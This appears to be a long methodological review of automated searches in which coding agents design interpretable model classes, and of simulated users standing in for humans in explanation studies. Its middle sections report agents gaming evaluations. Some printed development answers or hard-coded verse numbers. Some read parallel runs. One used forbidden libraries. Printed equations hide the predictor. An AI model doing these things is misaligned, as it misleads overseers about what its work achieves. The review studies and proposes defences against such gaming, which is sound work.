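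Even an honest search produces inflated scores if it reports the best of many attempts. Suppose that every design would get 71% of an unlimited supply of questions right. On 43 questions, some designs will do better than that by luck, and the best score grows with the number of designs:

| Designs tried | Expected best score on 43 questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| 467 | 0.90 |

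The figures in the table are calculated as if the designs' results were independent. The real designs answered the same questions and many were similar to one another, so the true inflation is smaller, but in the same direction.

Held-out tests remove this bias as long as nobody uses them to choose designs. Singh and colleagues highlight ten high-performing designs on a chart that shows held-out scores. If they picked the ten from that chart, those scores are probably a little too high too. The effect is weaker with 157 questions. Under the same assumptions, the best of 467 equally good designs would score a little over 0.81, which is still slightly above the highest score among the ten, TeacherStudentRuleSpline's 0.80.

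In another automated search, the improvement did not carry over to a new model. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers, a coding agent used results from six models to look for ways to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from only 32 of them. Across 34 candidate methods, the error on those six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

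The gains in *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build and improve other agents, also mostly failed to carry over to held-out cases. Over 25 runs, the selected candidates gained an average of 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 points on the held-out ones. In nine runs, the score rose on the development cases but fell on the held-out ones. In 19 runs, the winning version had solved at most one more development case than the runner-up, so luck must often have decided between them. Another cause was that in 14 runs the agent had specialised its candidate to the categories of task it could see.

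Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, reports a less discouraging case. Three searches, with 661 experiments between them, looked for better ways to combine economists' forecasts of growth in the euro area. Shin added the data for 2017–2025 only after the searches had ended, and used them once. The table shows each winner's error divided by the error of a simple average of the forecasts, so a number below 1 is an improvement:

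| Run | Experiments | During the search | On the later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three winners lost part of their advantage. Run 3 looked better than run 1 during the search but turned out worse than the simple average. With 36 quarters of later data, even the improvements in runs 1 and 2 are not statistically significant.

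Singh and colleagues' accuracy ranks seem to have held up better than this, since the ranks on the original datasets had a correlation of 0.78 with those on 16 new ones. The interpretability scores were a bigger problem.

### Descriptions that recite the answers

The coding agent had the development questions and their expected answers in plain text, and it controlled what `__str__` printed. The easiest way to help the evaluator answer a known question is to print the answer. For example, if a test question is about the prediction at (2, 0, 0), the class can run `predict` on that input and print the result below the equation. The extra line is true, but it only helps a reader who wants the prediction for that input.

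In four of the runs, Singh and colleagues found such descriptions by comparing each model's development and held-out scores. Most models did reasonably well on both or poorly on both, but a separate group scored high on the development tests and much lower on the held-out ones. Most of the clearest cases came from Codex at its highest reasoning effort. The researchers read these descriptions and found that many contained answers to the development tests.

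A lower held-out score doesn't prove that a description recites answers. The held-out tests were somewhat harder on average, with a pass rate of about 58%, compared with 64% on the other tests. The difference between the two scores also has a standard error of about 0.08 for a single model scoring around 0.7. Harder tests and noise could easily explain a drop of 0.10, but a drop of 0.30 is a good reason to read the description.

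After removing the suspect group, Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores for the remaining 228 models. If those models were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.57 to 0.72. The suspect models had high development scores and low held-out scores, and removing such models raises the correlation. If two scores were unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, deleting the one-eighth of models whose development score was more than 0.5 above their held-out score would create a correlation of 0.23. So the exclusion probably accounts for part of the 0.65, though not most of it. Singh and colleagues don't report the correlation with the suspect models included.

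The result supports the claim that development scores are moderately informative for models that don't recite answers. It is less useful to someone with only a development score, because identifying the models to exclude required the held-out tests.

Askarbekuly and colleagues saw the same behaviour in programs that identify which verses of the Quran a person has recited. They gave Claude Code and Codex the same task and the same 258 recordings, three times each, without a held-out set. Codex's average error score was 0.007 and Claude Code's was 0.078. But Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, largely as answers for individual recordings, while Claude Code's contained none. Three runs per agent on one task are weak evidence about either agent in general, but they show that a production agent may memorise answers even when nobody has set up the task as a trap.

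### Keeping the answers away from the agent

Singh and colleagues suggest putting the tests behind an interface, so that the agent never sees the questions or the expected answers. This would prevent copying, but selection bias would remain because the agent would still keep designs that had scored well by luck.

Generating new questions each round helps with both problems. With new coefficients and inputs, there are no fixed answers to memorise, and a design that scored well by luck would have to be lucky again to be kept. But scores from different rounds are no longer comparable, because one round's questions may be easier, so the evaluation also has to test the current best design on the new questions. This takes another 43 calls, which would cost about 21 cents with GPT-4o.

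In their second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out set, told both agents about it, removed the expected answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from each other. The isolation was necessary because agents had read the work of parallel runs and left notes for future ones. After these changes, the agents stopped memorising answers. Codex then had a lower average error than Claude Code on held-out detection and splitting (0.085 against 0.121), so its earlier programs had contained a good general method alongside the memorised answers. Since all four changes were made at once, nobody can tell which mattered most.

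Somebody should also read the descriptions. A program can reduce the reading by searching the class's code for the inputs used in the tests and flagging any printout that lists predictions for particular inputs. Askarbekuly and colleagues could use an even simpler program that counts six-digit strings, because every verse number in their data has six digits.

The held-out tests stay useful only if the search never uses their results. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which describes an automated search for more efficient agent software, freezes each candidate before the held-out evaluation and rejects any that fail, without letting the search repair them. Another option is to develop the whole method on different data. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026), Kumar, Cohen and Cohen chose their prompts and settings on ten tasks and reported results on others. Singh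 and colleagues' 157 held-out questions are now public, so any new search will need new questions.

### HingeEBM's printed equation

None of these precautions would catch a description that works well on new questions but describes a different model. HingeEBM, the most accurate of the ten highlighted designs, comes close to this case. It predicts in two stages.

In the first stage, it gives each feature a curve made of straight pieces. The building blocks are hinge terms, which are zero on one side of a point t (a "knot") and rise in a straight line on the other:

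$$\max(0,\,x_j-t)\quad\text{and}\quad\max(0,\,t-x_j).$$

Each feature has two knots. A lasso then chooses which terms to keep, and the result is the first-stage prediction ŷ⁽¹⁾. In the second stage, if enough variation remains in the errors, an EBM learns to predict them. The final prediction adds the two:

$$\hat y=\hat y^{(1)}+\hat y^{(2)}_{\text{EBM}}.$$

The printed description leaves out the EBM completely. It also simplifies the first stage, by merging all of a feature's hinge terms into one slope. Singh and colleagues fitted HingeEBM to 300 rows from the rule

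$$y=2x_0+0.5x_1+f(x_2)+\varepsilon,$$

where f(x₂) is 1.5x₂ when x₂ is positive and 0.3x₂ otherwise. A fourth feature has no effect. Under the heading "Ridge Regression", the model prints:

```
y = 1.9688*x0 + 0.5194*x1 + 1.5351*x2 - 0.1190
```

The heading is wrong, since the first stage is a lasso on hinge terms. With x₀ and x₁ set to 0, the equation compares with the true function as follows:

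| x₂ | True function | Printed equation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.60 | −3.19 | −2.59 |
| −1 | −0.30 | −1.65 | −1.35 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.42 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.95 | −0.05 |

The slope of 1.54 is close to the slope for positive values of x₂ alone. Singh and colleagues describe it as an approximate average of the effect of x₂, but the average of 0.3 and 1.5 is 0.9. The slope is too high because `__str__`, when it merges the terms, treats a hinge of the first kind as if x₂ were always above the knot. The printed line therefore extends the upper end of the curve to the lower end.

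Hinges of the second kind can cause a worse error. According to the paper, `__str__` handles them symmetrically, which means it treats x as if it were always below the knot. If a feature has a V-shaped effect, so that the outcome rises equally in both directions from the middle, the first stage can fit it with one hinge of each kind. Their slopes are equal and opposite, so they cancel and the printout shows no effect.

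According to the paper, the hidden EBM captures the bend in x₂, but the EBM may not even run in this example, because the paper is unclear about when the second stage starts. If the second stage starts only when the first leaves more than 10% of the outcome's variance unexplained, the EBM would not run here, since even a straight line leaves only about 4% unexplained (assuming standard normal features). The hinges would then account for the bend, and the whole mismatch would come from merging them. Either way, the reader gets the wrong answer for negative x₂.

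### Why the model still passes

HingeEBM scored 0.71 on the held-out tests and ordinary linear regression scored 0.69. The scores are close because the evaluator read a linear equation in both cases.

On the artificial datasets, that equation often describes HingeEBM well, because many of the datasets follow a linear rule and the hinges and the EBM have little to add. When the relationship isn't linear, whether an answer from the equation passes depends on the input in the question. At x₂ = 2 it would pass with a tolerance of 0.1, but at x₂ = −2 it would fail with any sensible tolerance. Questions about which feature matters most require only the rough sizes of the coefficients. If the answer key comes from the true rule, the mark doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

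The accuracy datasets are more complicated, so the hidden EBM contributes much more to the predictions, and the printed equation is no longer close to the whole model.

Somebody could easily exploit this gap. A class could fit both a ridge regression and TabPFN, print the ridge equation and predict with TabPFN. Its accuracy rank would be TabPFN's 0.16. Its interpretability score would be close to linear regression's 0.69, minus any points lost on questions where TabPFN's answer differs from the equation's. The class would do about as well as HingeEBM on both measures, but the printed equation would not describe the model that makes the predictions.

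A stricter evaluator doesn't solve the problem. HingeEBM's score fell to 0.50 with GPT-5.4 as the reader, but GPT-5.4 received the same text and couldn't have detected an EBM that the text doesn't mention.

Marking answers against the fitted model is a better defence, but it may also have a gap. In their table, Singh and colleagues describe DualPathSparseSymbolic as using a blend of complex models for "batch prediction" and a "single-row equation" for display. This could mean that `predict` uses the equation when it receives one row and the complex models when it receives many. If so, predictions tested one at a time would match the printout perfectly, while the accuracy evaluation would measure the complex models. The released code should show whether this happens.

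### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the predictions implied by a printed description match the model's actual predictions. To measure it, let g(x) be the prediction that follows from the text and ŷ the output of `predict`. On the test rows,

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(\hat y_i-g(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(\hat y_i-\bar{\hat y}\big)^2},$$

where the bar stands for the average prediction. F is 1 if the description reproduces every prediction, and 0 if it does no better than always giving the average. The true outcomes don't appear in the formula, so an inaccurate model can still have perfect fidelity.

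The check takes four steps:

1. Fit the class to real training data and save the printed description.
2. Turn the description into a function g without looking at the class's code. A short program can do this for equations and trees. For other formats, a language model can write the function from the text, and a person can check a few rows by hand.
3. Run g and `predict` on the rows left out of the fitting. Run `predict` twice, once on all the rows together and once on each row separately.
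4. Report F, the share of rows on which g falls within a set tolerance of the prediction, and the largest differences.

Real data matter because a hidden component may have no effect on a simple artificial dataset. The last step requires more than F because F is an average, which can be high even when the error is large for some inputs. In the HingeEBM example, if the model's predictions match the true function exactly and the features are standard normal, F is 0.83. Yet the printed equation is within a tenth of a standard deviation of the prediction for only about 54% of inputs, nearly all of them with positive x₂.

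A stricter rule does away with the separate check. The examiner ignores `predict` and ranks the accuracy of g itself, so that both axes of the chart describe the same thing. Under the same assumptions, and taking 0.3 as the standard deviation of the noise, the example gives these errors on new data:

| Source of the predictions | RMSE |
|---|---|
| HingeEBM's `predict`, at best | 0.30 |
| The best possible linear equation | 0.47 |
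| HingeEBM's printed equation | 0.99 |

So a reader who wanted to work from an equation would be much better off with ordinary linear regression. One example with a sharp bend can't show how the printed equation would rank across 65 datasets, but its rank would probably be far from 0.19.

The stricter rule still allows a designer to use a complex model during training. An agent did something similar in experiments by Kumar and colleagues, who asked coding agents to write readable if-then classifiers without importing any library in the finished program. But in 10 of 24 runs, OpenAI's Sol downloaded existing learning software. In one, it fitted a decision tree and copied the tree's splits into its answer as rules. When the researchers explicitly forbade this and repeated the runs, Sol's average error on the seven main datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

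Kumar and colleagues call this specification gaming, which is reasonable because they wanted to know how well agents write rules themselves. But the copied rules are fine for someone who has to read the classifier, because they are the whole program and so have perfect fidelity.

For a search to produce faithful descriptions, its evaluation script should check fidelity, because an instruction in the prompt may not be enough. Shin told the agent not to combine the method it was tuning with others, but also encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled, and the searches drifted into combinations that scored better. A search for readable models could follow *SoL-Pi*, where candidates compete on efficiency only if they stay within fixed capability limits that the agent can't change. It could similarly require a minimum fidelity on real data before either score is considered.

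### The front without hidden predictors

In their table of the ten highlighted designs, Singh and colleagues list a separate predictor for four. HingeEBM uses an EBM, and HybridGAM uses a hidden random forest. DualPathSparseSymbolic and TeacherStudentRuleSpline print a short formula but use larger models for batch predictions. These four are among the five most accurate of the ten designs.

The fifth is DistilledTreeBlendAtlas. Its entry describes a ridge model trained to imitate boosted trees and a random forest, with "nonnegative blending", but doesn't make clear what is blended. The design qualifies as readable if the ridge model makes the predictions alone, but not if the blend also includes the trees at prediction time. Its rank of 0.25 is suspiciously good for a ridge model, since ordinary linear regression ranks 0.60 or worse, although the ridge model may use more than the original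 features. Reading its `predict` method would show whether it calls the trees.

Removing the designs with separate predictors changes the front as follows (TabPFN stays on it throughout):

| Designs kept | Designs on the front | Best rank | Dominated area, with TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | HingeEBM, TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Without the four | DistilledTreeBlendAtlas, SparseSignedBasisPursuit, HingeGAM | 0.25 | 0.58 |
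| Also without DistilledTreeBlendAtlas | SparseSignedBasisPursuit, HingeGAM | 0.48 | 0.46 |

A rank of 0.25 would still be close to TabPFN's 0.16, whereas 0.48 is near the middle of the pool. Among these ten, then, one class with an unclear description determines whether the search found a design that is both readable and nearly as accurate as a black box. The other 457 designs may include something better. The published ranks also come from the full pool, so they would all change a little if the examiner removed the designs with hidden predictors and reranked the rest.

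Even the last row may reflect too lenient a standard. Singh and colleagues write that eight of the ten designs use a display strategy that the agent optimised separately from the model. HingeGAM is probably one of the eight, because it follows SmartAdditive in printing a nearly straight curve as a straight line, though this approximation is much milder than HingeEBM's. If the examiner required the display to match the model exactly, perhaps only TinyDTDepth2 and WinsorizedSparseOLS would remain, and the best rank would be 0.58.

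The search still produced SparseSignedBasisPursuit, which has a better rank than linear regression (0.48 against at least 0.60) and a higher interpretability score (0.76 against 0.69), with no separate predictor in its entry. The gap in rank is larger than the rough significance threshold of 0.10, but the gap in score is about eleven questions and could be partly luck.

### Whether the display may differ from the predictor

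Singh and colleagues count recited answers as reward hacking, but they present separating display from prediction as a design pattern. They argue that an agent can call `predict` when it needs an accurate number, but needs a short, usable summary to understand the data. HingeEBM's summary gives the sign and approximate size of every feature's effect in one line. They also report that agents analysed data better with these models, a result the next section examines.

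Different runs independently arrived at the same idea. A design called RidgeRFResid prints a ridge equation and adds a correction from a hidden random forest, multiplied by 0.6. It scored 0.67 and ranked within two places of HingeEBM in accuracy. Singh and colleagues take the repetition as a sign of a useful pattern. One would also expect it from a search that rewards a simple printout and an accurate predictor separately, and never compares the two on the data used to measure accuracy.

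Rudin's objection to explanations of black boxes applies directly to HingeEBM. She argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, it would be the original model and nobody would need the black box. If HingeEBM's printed equation predicts about as well as the full model, the EBM is unnecessary, and if it predicts worse, the reader is studying a different model from the one in use. That difference may be acceptable when an agent is taking a first look at the data, but it is harder to accept when the model decides who gets a loan.

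Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) show in *Fairwashing* how an explanation that closely matches a model can still mislead an auditor. They start with a black box that treats groups of people unequally and search through many short rule lists that imitate it. Some of these lists closely match the black box's decisions but look considerably fairer. A dishonest company could publish one of them as its explanation. High average fidelity is therefore not enough reason to trust an explanation if whoever chose it also cares how it looks.

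Nobody designed HingeEBM to hide discrimination, but its search, like the fairwashing method, chose descriptions for a quality other than how accurately they describe the model. Unlike that method, it had no fidelity requirement. Given a table of mortgage applications, HingeEBM prints a coefficient for gender. The hidden EBM can add to that effect, cancel it or apply it only to some applicants without changing the printout.

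A short summary of a complex model is defensible if it is labelled as a summary. HingeEBM could print "approximate summary; predictions also use an EBM not shown here", followed by the summary's fidelity to the full model on the test rows. The chart should then either rank HingeEBM's accuracy using only the printed equation or score its interpretability using a description that includes the EBM.

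## Testing whether the score predicts human understanding or better analysis

A high agent interpretability score might mean that software agents analyse data better with a model, or that people understand the model better. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an agent can do arithmetic that a person would get wrong but can lack access to a diagram that a person would understand. Singh and colleagues ran an experiment on data analysis but did not test people.

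### The BLADE experiment

BLADE is a benchmark for agents that analyse data. It has 13 datasets, each with a research question and a reference analysis by expert data scientists and researchers. Singh and colleagues gave the questions to four agents: GitHub's Copilot running Gemini 2.5 Pro, Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex running GPT-5.3. Each agent worked under four conditions:

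- **Standard tools:** the prompt told the agent to use common interpretable models from Python packages such as scikit-learn, imodels and statsmodels.
- **New package:** the agent could also use the ten highlighted designs from the search, and the prompt pointed to a README file that explained how to use them.
- **imodels** and **InterpretML:** these two controls kept the wording of the new-package prompt but pointed to an existing package instead.

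Every agent analysed every dataset three times under each condition, which makes 624 analyses. GPT-4o compared each one with the experts' analysis and marked it from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity. It did this three times per analysis, so each combination of dataset, condition and agent has nine evaluations. These are the averages, with the controls shown as changes from standard tools:

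| Agent | Standard tools | New package | Change | imodels | InterpretML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.36 | 7.52 | +72.5% | −1.8% | +2.1% |
| Copilot (Sonnet 4.5) | 5.37 | 7.90 | +47.0% | −2.4% | +3.4% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 6.16 | 8.15 | +32.3% | – | – |
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | 8.09 | 8.73 | +7.9% | +2.7% | +2.8% |

(Singh and colleagues plot the control results for Claude Code without giving the numbers.)

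In Singh and colleagues' table, scores improved in 51 of the 52 pairings of agent and dataset. The exception is Copilot with Sonnet 4.5, which fell from 7.9 to 7.7 on the caschools dataset, although they write that all four agents improved on all 13 datasets. By chance alone, an agent's scores would change in the same direction on 12 or more of the 13 datasets only about 0.3% of the time. For Codex, though, three datasets account for 60% of the total gain, and the average improvement on the other ten was only about a third of a point.

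### What could explain the gains

The marks GPT-4o gave are the weakest part of the evidence. The coding agent had designed most of the printed descriptions for GPT-4o to read, so an analysis that repeats their wording may get a higher mark from it than from a human expert. Singh and colleagues reasonably argue that the experts' reference analyses make the judging easier, but some of the extra marks may be for fuller reporting. On a dataset about contests between groups of capuchin monkeys, Codex and Claude Code each gained 2.7 points for completeness because they reported the direction of effects, not just their significance. That makes a report more useful, but doesn't necessarily make its conclusion more correct.

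The scores also cluster near the top. With the new package, 23 of the 52 averages lie between 8.5 and 8.8, which is about what an analysis gets for two 9s and an 8. If GPT-4o rarely gives higher scores, Codex's scores could not have risen much, and its small gain is weak evidence about whether strong agents benefit. Experts could check both problems by grading a random sample of perhaps 60 analyses without knowing which tools the agent had used.

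The two controls show that mentioning a package in the prompt isn't enough to produce the gains, but they don't separate the effect of the models from the effect of their documentation. An agent that reads a README on how to use ten models may be guided to a sensible analysis, for instance by fitting several models and reporting every coefficient. Weaker agents would benefit most from such guidance, and they did gain the most, which fits this explanation.

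The documentation may account for some of the improvement. Singh and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the coefficients that HingeEBM prints. On a dataset about mortgage lending, those coefficients showed a small effect of gender, and the average for Copilot with Gemini rose from 4.6 to 8.6. But the agents with standard tools already had linear regression, whose held-out score is only 0.02 below HingeEBM's. An ordinary regression on the same table also prints a coefficient for gender, and statsmodels adds its standard error. A difference of 0.02 in readability can't plausibly explain a jump of four points. It seems more likely that the agent used its tools differently, and a README written for ordinary linear regression would test that directly.

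### The correlation that the paper asserts

In their discussion, Singh and colleagues cite a "strong correlation between held-out agent interpretability scores and downstream performance", but they give no coefficient, and none of their figures or tables compares the two. A coefficient would have been hard to get from BLADE, because the agents received all ten designs at once and the designs' scores only range from 0.68 to 0.80. The experiment supports the claim that this package, with its documentation, earns higher marks from GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that a model with a score of 0.8 is more useful to an agent than one with 0.6.

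To test that, an examiner could give an agent one model class at a time, with the same README template for each. The number of classes matters most. With ten classes, a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.89, which is nearly useless. With 30 classes, the interval would be about 0.31 to 0.79. Thirty classes, 13 datasets and three runs make 1,170 analyses for one agent, a little under twice as many as in the original experiment. The classes should include accurate ones with low scores and inaccurate ones with high scores, so the examiner can tell whether readability or accuracy helped.

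### Simulated users in five human studies

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their tests measure interpretability for people, and suggest that better simulated users might eventually help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) already treats a positive correlation between simulatability and people's evaluations of explanations as established, and uses an automated reader to approximate how useful explanations are to humans.

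The broadest test so far comes from Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They adapted five published human studies and ran them with 14 language models as participants. For each study, they compared the models' ranking of the explanations with the human one, using Spearman's rank correlation (1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse):

| Human study | Human result | Language-model version | Mean correlation |
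|---|---|---|---|
| 70 healthcare professionals edited training data to improve a diabetes classifier | A combined dashboard beat one about the data, which beat one about the model | Up to 100 runs per dashboard, five attempts each | 0.57 |
| Non-experts learned to predict blood alcohol verdicts | 63.6% correct with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones, 59.0% with none | 300 questions about an invented rule | 0.71 |
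| Non-experts predicted incomes, some with AI advice | Advice with similar cases beat no advice, which beat advice with feature weights | 416 cases | 0.67 |
| People rated advice on how to get a rejected loan approved | They were less willing to follow costlier plans | 200 plans | 0.51 |
| People rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | Six types of explanation, ranked by average rating | 77 rounds of ratings | 0.76 |

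The correlation with the human order averaged 0.65 overall. GPT-5 mini did best at 0.88 and Gemma 3 27B worst at 0.31, with GPT-4o at 0.62. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced the human order perfectly for teaching and income prediction, but its correlation for editing training data was −0.50.

An average correlation of 0.65 is encouraging, but weaker evidence than it sounds. Three of the five studies rank only three conditions, and a random order of three has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. The loan study measures whether a language model is less willing to follow costlier plans, without comparing models with people on the same plans, so its correlation of 0.76 could mean that the model responds to cost more strongly than people do. Kenny and colleagues also treat each human ranking as exact, although the conditions in the blood alcohol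 study were about two percentage points apart and could easily have ranked differently with other participants.

None of the five studies had people work out a fitted model's predictions from its printed description. The teaching study came closest, since its participants had to apply what they had learned to new cases.

### When a biased reader still gets the order right

A language model doesn't have to match people's scores to rank descriptions correctly. Let h be the average human score for a description and e the amount by which the language model's score differs from it. Kenny and colleagues show that the order of descriptions A and B is sure to survive if

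$$|e_A-e_B|<|h_A-h_B|.$$

For a language model to rank two descriptions as people do, its errors on them have to differ by less than the gap between the human scores. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues described earlier, people got 77% right with decision trees and 64% with logistic regression, a gap of 13 points. Suppose a language model gets 90% with the trees and 85% with the regressions. Its errors, measured as its score minus the human score, are 13 and 21 points. They differ by 8 points, which is less than the human gap, so the trees stay ahead. If it gets 95% with the regressions instead, the errors are 13 and 31 points. They differ by 18 points, and the order reverses.

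The second case is quite realistic, because language models may handle equations much more easily than people do. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 0.69 for linear regression and 0.66 for a tree with at most eight leaves, so it did not do clearly better with the tree. The results suggest such a difference between language models and people, but the tasks and layouts differ too much for a proper comparison with Slack and colleagues' participants.

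The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a large difference in errors does no harm if it widens the human gap. More importantly, nobody can check the condition without knowing the human scores. It is most likely to hold when the human gap is large. Across 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies, Kenny and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between the size of the human difference and the share of language models that reproduced its direction. The condition is also more likely to hold when the language model has similar biases towards both descriptions, which is more likely for two trees of different sizes than for a tree and an equation.

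### What 100 samples can establish

Kenny and colleagues also redrew samples of different sizes from their results. With 100 samples, they recovered an average of 93.4% of the pairwise orderings, and with 300 they recovered 96.7%. These percentages measure agreement with the ordering that the same language model produced on the full data (or, for the loan study, with the direction of its correlation), not agreement with people.

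Gemma 4 31B's ranking settled faster than any other model's, but its correlation with the human results was 0.60, slightly below average. A hundred samples may be enough to find out how a language model ranks the descriptions, but more samples can't bring that ranking closer to the human one.

### Which human results carry over

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one human study with seven language models. The original study compared counterfactual explanations ("if he had drunk less, he would have been under the limit") with causal ones, in a familiar setting, drink-driving, and an unfamiliar one, chemical safety. Participants rated how helpful explanations were for 16 cases, predicted a system's output for 16 more, and stated their confidence in the predictions.

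The models had nine results to reproduce, from statistical tests of how explanation type, familiarity and their interaction affected each of the three measures. The best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, matched six. If each result had an even chance of matching, a model would match six or more about a quarter of the time, so this is modest evidence, especially since these were the best of seven models. It is more informative that all seven did best on the prediction results and worst on confidence. Averaging repeated runs improved agreement in 11 of 14 comparisons and never reduced it.

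Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*. They asked 38 people to classify irises into two species from four measurements, with an explanation from LIME, an explanation based on similar flowers, or no explanation. They also collected 38 responses each from GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. People were significantly more accurate with either explanation than without one (overall test, p = 0.002). GPT-4o's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, although it rated both explanations far above having none.

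The likely reason is that everyone also saw the average measurements of each species. GPT-4o could classify a flower from those alone, which is the same kind of shortcut Poché and colleagues found with text classifiers. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can't yet replace human judges.

Their statistics also show that 38 responses from one language model don't vary the way responses from 38 people do. The F statistic divides the variation between conditions by the variation within them. For ratings of understandability, it was 23 for people and 5,385 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o must have given nearly the same ratings every time. For accuracy, GPT-4o's F was 1.00, exactly what it would be if 113 of its 114 results were identical. Repeated sampling measures a language model's inconsistency, which can be close to zero, and doesn't reproduce the differences between people.

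A simulated user can exaggerate the size of an effect even when it gets the direction right. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of a related answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 15 correct answers in 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. On the same task, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for weak language models and 15 for strong ones, averaged over explanations from three models.

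Part of that difference may arise because the language models could decline to infer an answer, which probably lowered their accuracy without explanations. On one type of question, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. But on the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched people's answers only about 60% of the time. An examiner who had relied on the language models would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful, when the explanations mostly made people more confident.

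*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reviews earlier work on simulated participants and describes the same problem. Simulated participants may get the direction of an effect right but its strength wrong.

### Simulated users and different groups of people

A simulated user may also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers of an online shop's AI agent. The study is about customer service, not explanations, but its participants were unusually varied. They came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups, and each completed four of 18 tasks.

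On all 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending only on which language model played the customer. To compare simulated customers with real ones, the researchers divided 18 tasks into six difficulty levels and averaged the gap in success rates across the levels. The average gap was 15.1 percentage points for American participants. It was 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

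Some of the gap would appear even if the simulation were perfect. Seshadri and colleagues assigned difficulty from five simulated runs per task, and a task that usually succeeds one time in five has a 33% chance of failing all five. Such a task would look impossible with simulated customers but only hard with real ones. This effect can't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups drew from the same tasks.

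The equivalent concern for printed descriptions is that one language model can't stand in for doctors, loan applicants and statisticians all at once, because it can still multiply when told to play a loan applicant.

### Choosing between simulated users and people

If the claim is about software agents, the examiner doesn't need human participants. The evaluator should then be the language model that the agents use, and the better follow-up is an analysis task like BLADE. For claims about people, the evidence supports using simulated users to prepare a human study and narrow down the candidates:

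1. **Pilot the questions.** Language models can reveal ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys before anyone pays participants. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants in this way, with groups of 50 trying out a study that people will later answer.
2. **Use several model families.** *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared language models with matched human participants and found significant differences for some models but not others. Three families, each with the no-description baseline, are a sensible minimum.
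3. **Start with about 100 different questions per description.** Asking one question 100 times is no substitute. Add questions until the intervals are narrow enough for the decision.
4. **Drop the clear losers.** If all the families put a description far behind a similar one, people probably would too.
5. **Recruit people for the rest.** This applies to close results, to comparisons between different kinds of description, and whenever the families disagree. Confidence, trust and effort also need real participants, as do decisions about specific groups such as patients or clinicians.

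The number of questions in step 3 depends on the smallest difference that matters. Let d be the share of questions on which two descriptions lead to different results, and δ the true difference between their scores. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the examiner needs roughly

$$n=\frac{7.84\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

questions. In the earlier comparison of two models, d was 30/157, or 0.19, which gives:

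| Difference in score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 60 |
| 0.10 | 140 |
| 0.05 | 590 |

A hundred questions are therefore enough to detect a difference of about 0.12. Detecting a difference of 0.022, like the one between counterfactual and causal explanations in the blood alcohol study, would take about 3,000 questions.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies has people and language models answer the same questions from the same printed descriptions of fitted models. That experiment would be fairly cheap and would test the human claim directly:

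1. **Choose 30 fitted models.** They should include equations, trees, rule lists and additive models, with agent interpretability scores from about 0.2 to 0.8. Each printed description has to match what the model actually predicts, so HingeEBM's usual printout would not qualify.
2. **Write 40 questions for each model.** They should cover the six categories of the original tests, use new coefficients, and take their answers from the fitted model.
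3. **Recruit 200 people.** Each person reads six descriptions and answers four questions about each, which gives 160 answers per description. Half the participants should be data analysts and half laypeople. They get a calculator and a time limit, and the software records how long each answer takes.
4. **Give language models the same text.** At least three families answer all 1,200 questions without running code.
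5. **Measure the baselines.** A further group of people and the same language models answer without any description.

At $10 per person, the 200 main participants would cost $2,000. At the rate estimated earlier, GPT-4o's answers would cost about $6.

The main result would be the correlation between human and language-model scores across the 30 descriptions. A correlation of 0.65 would have a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.82, which is wide but clearly above zero. Noise in the human scores shouldn't be a serious problem. Each human score is based on 160 answers, so its standard error is about 0.04, or somewhat more because each person gives four of those answers. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, this noise would reduce a perfect correlation only to about 0.95.

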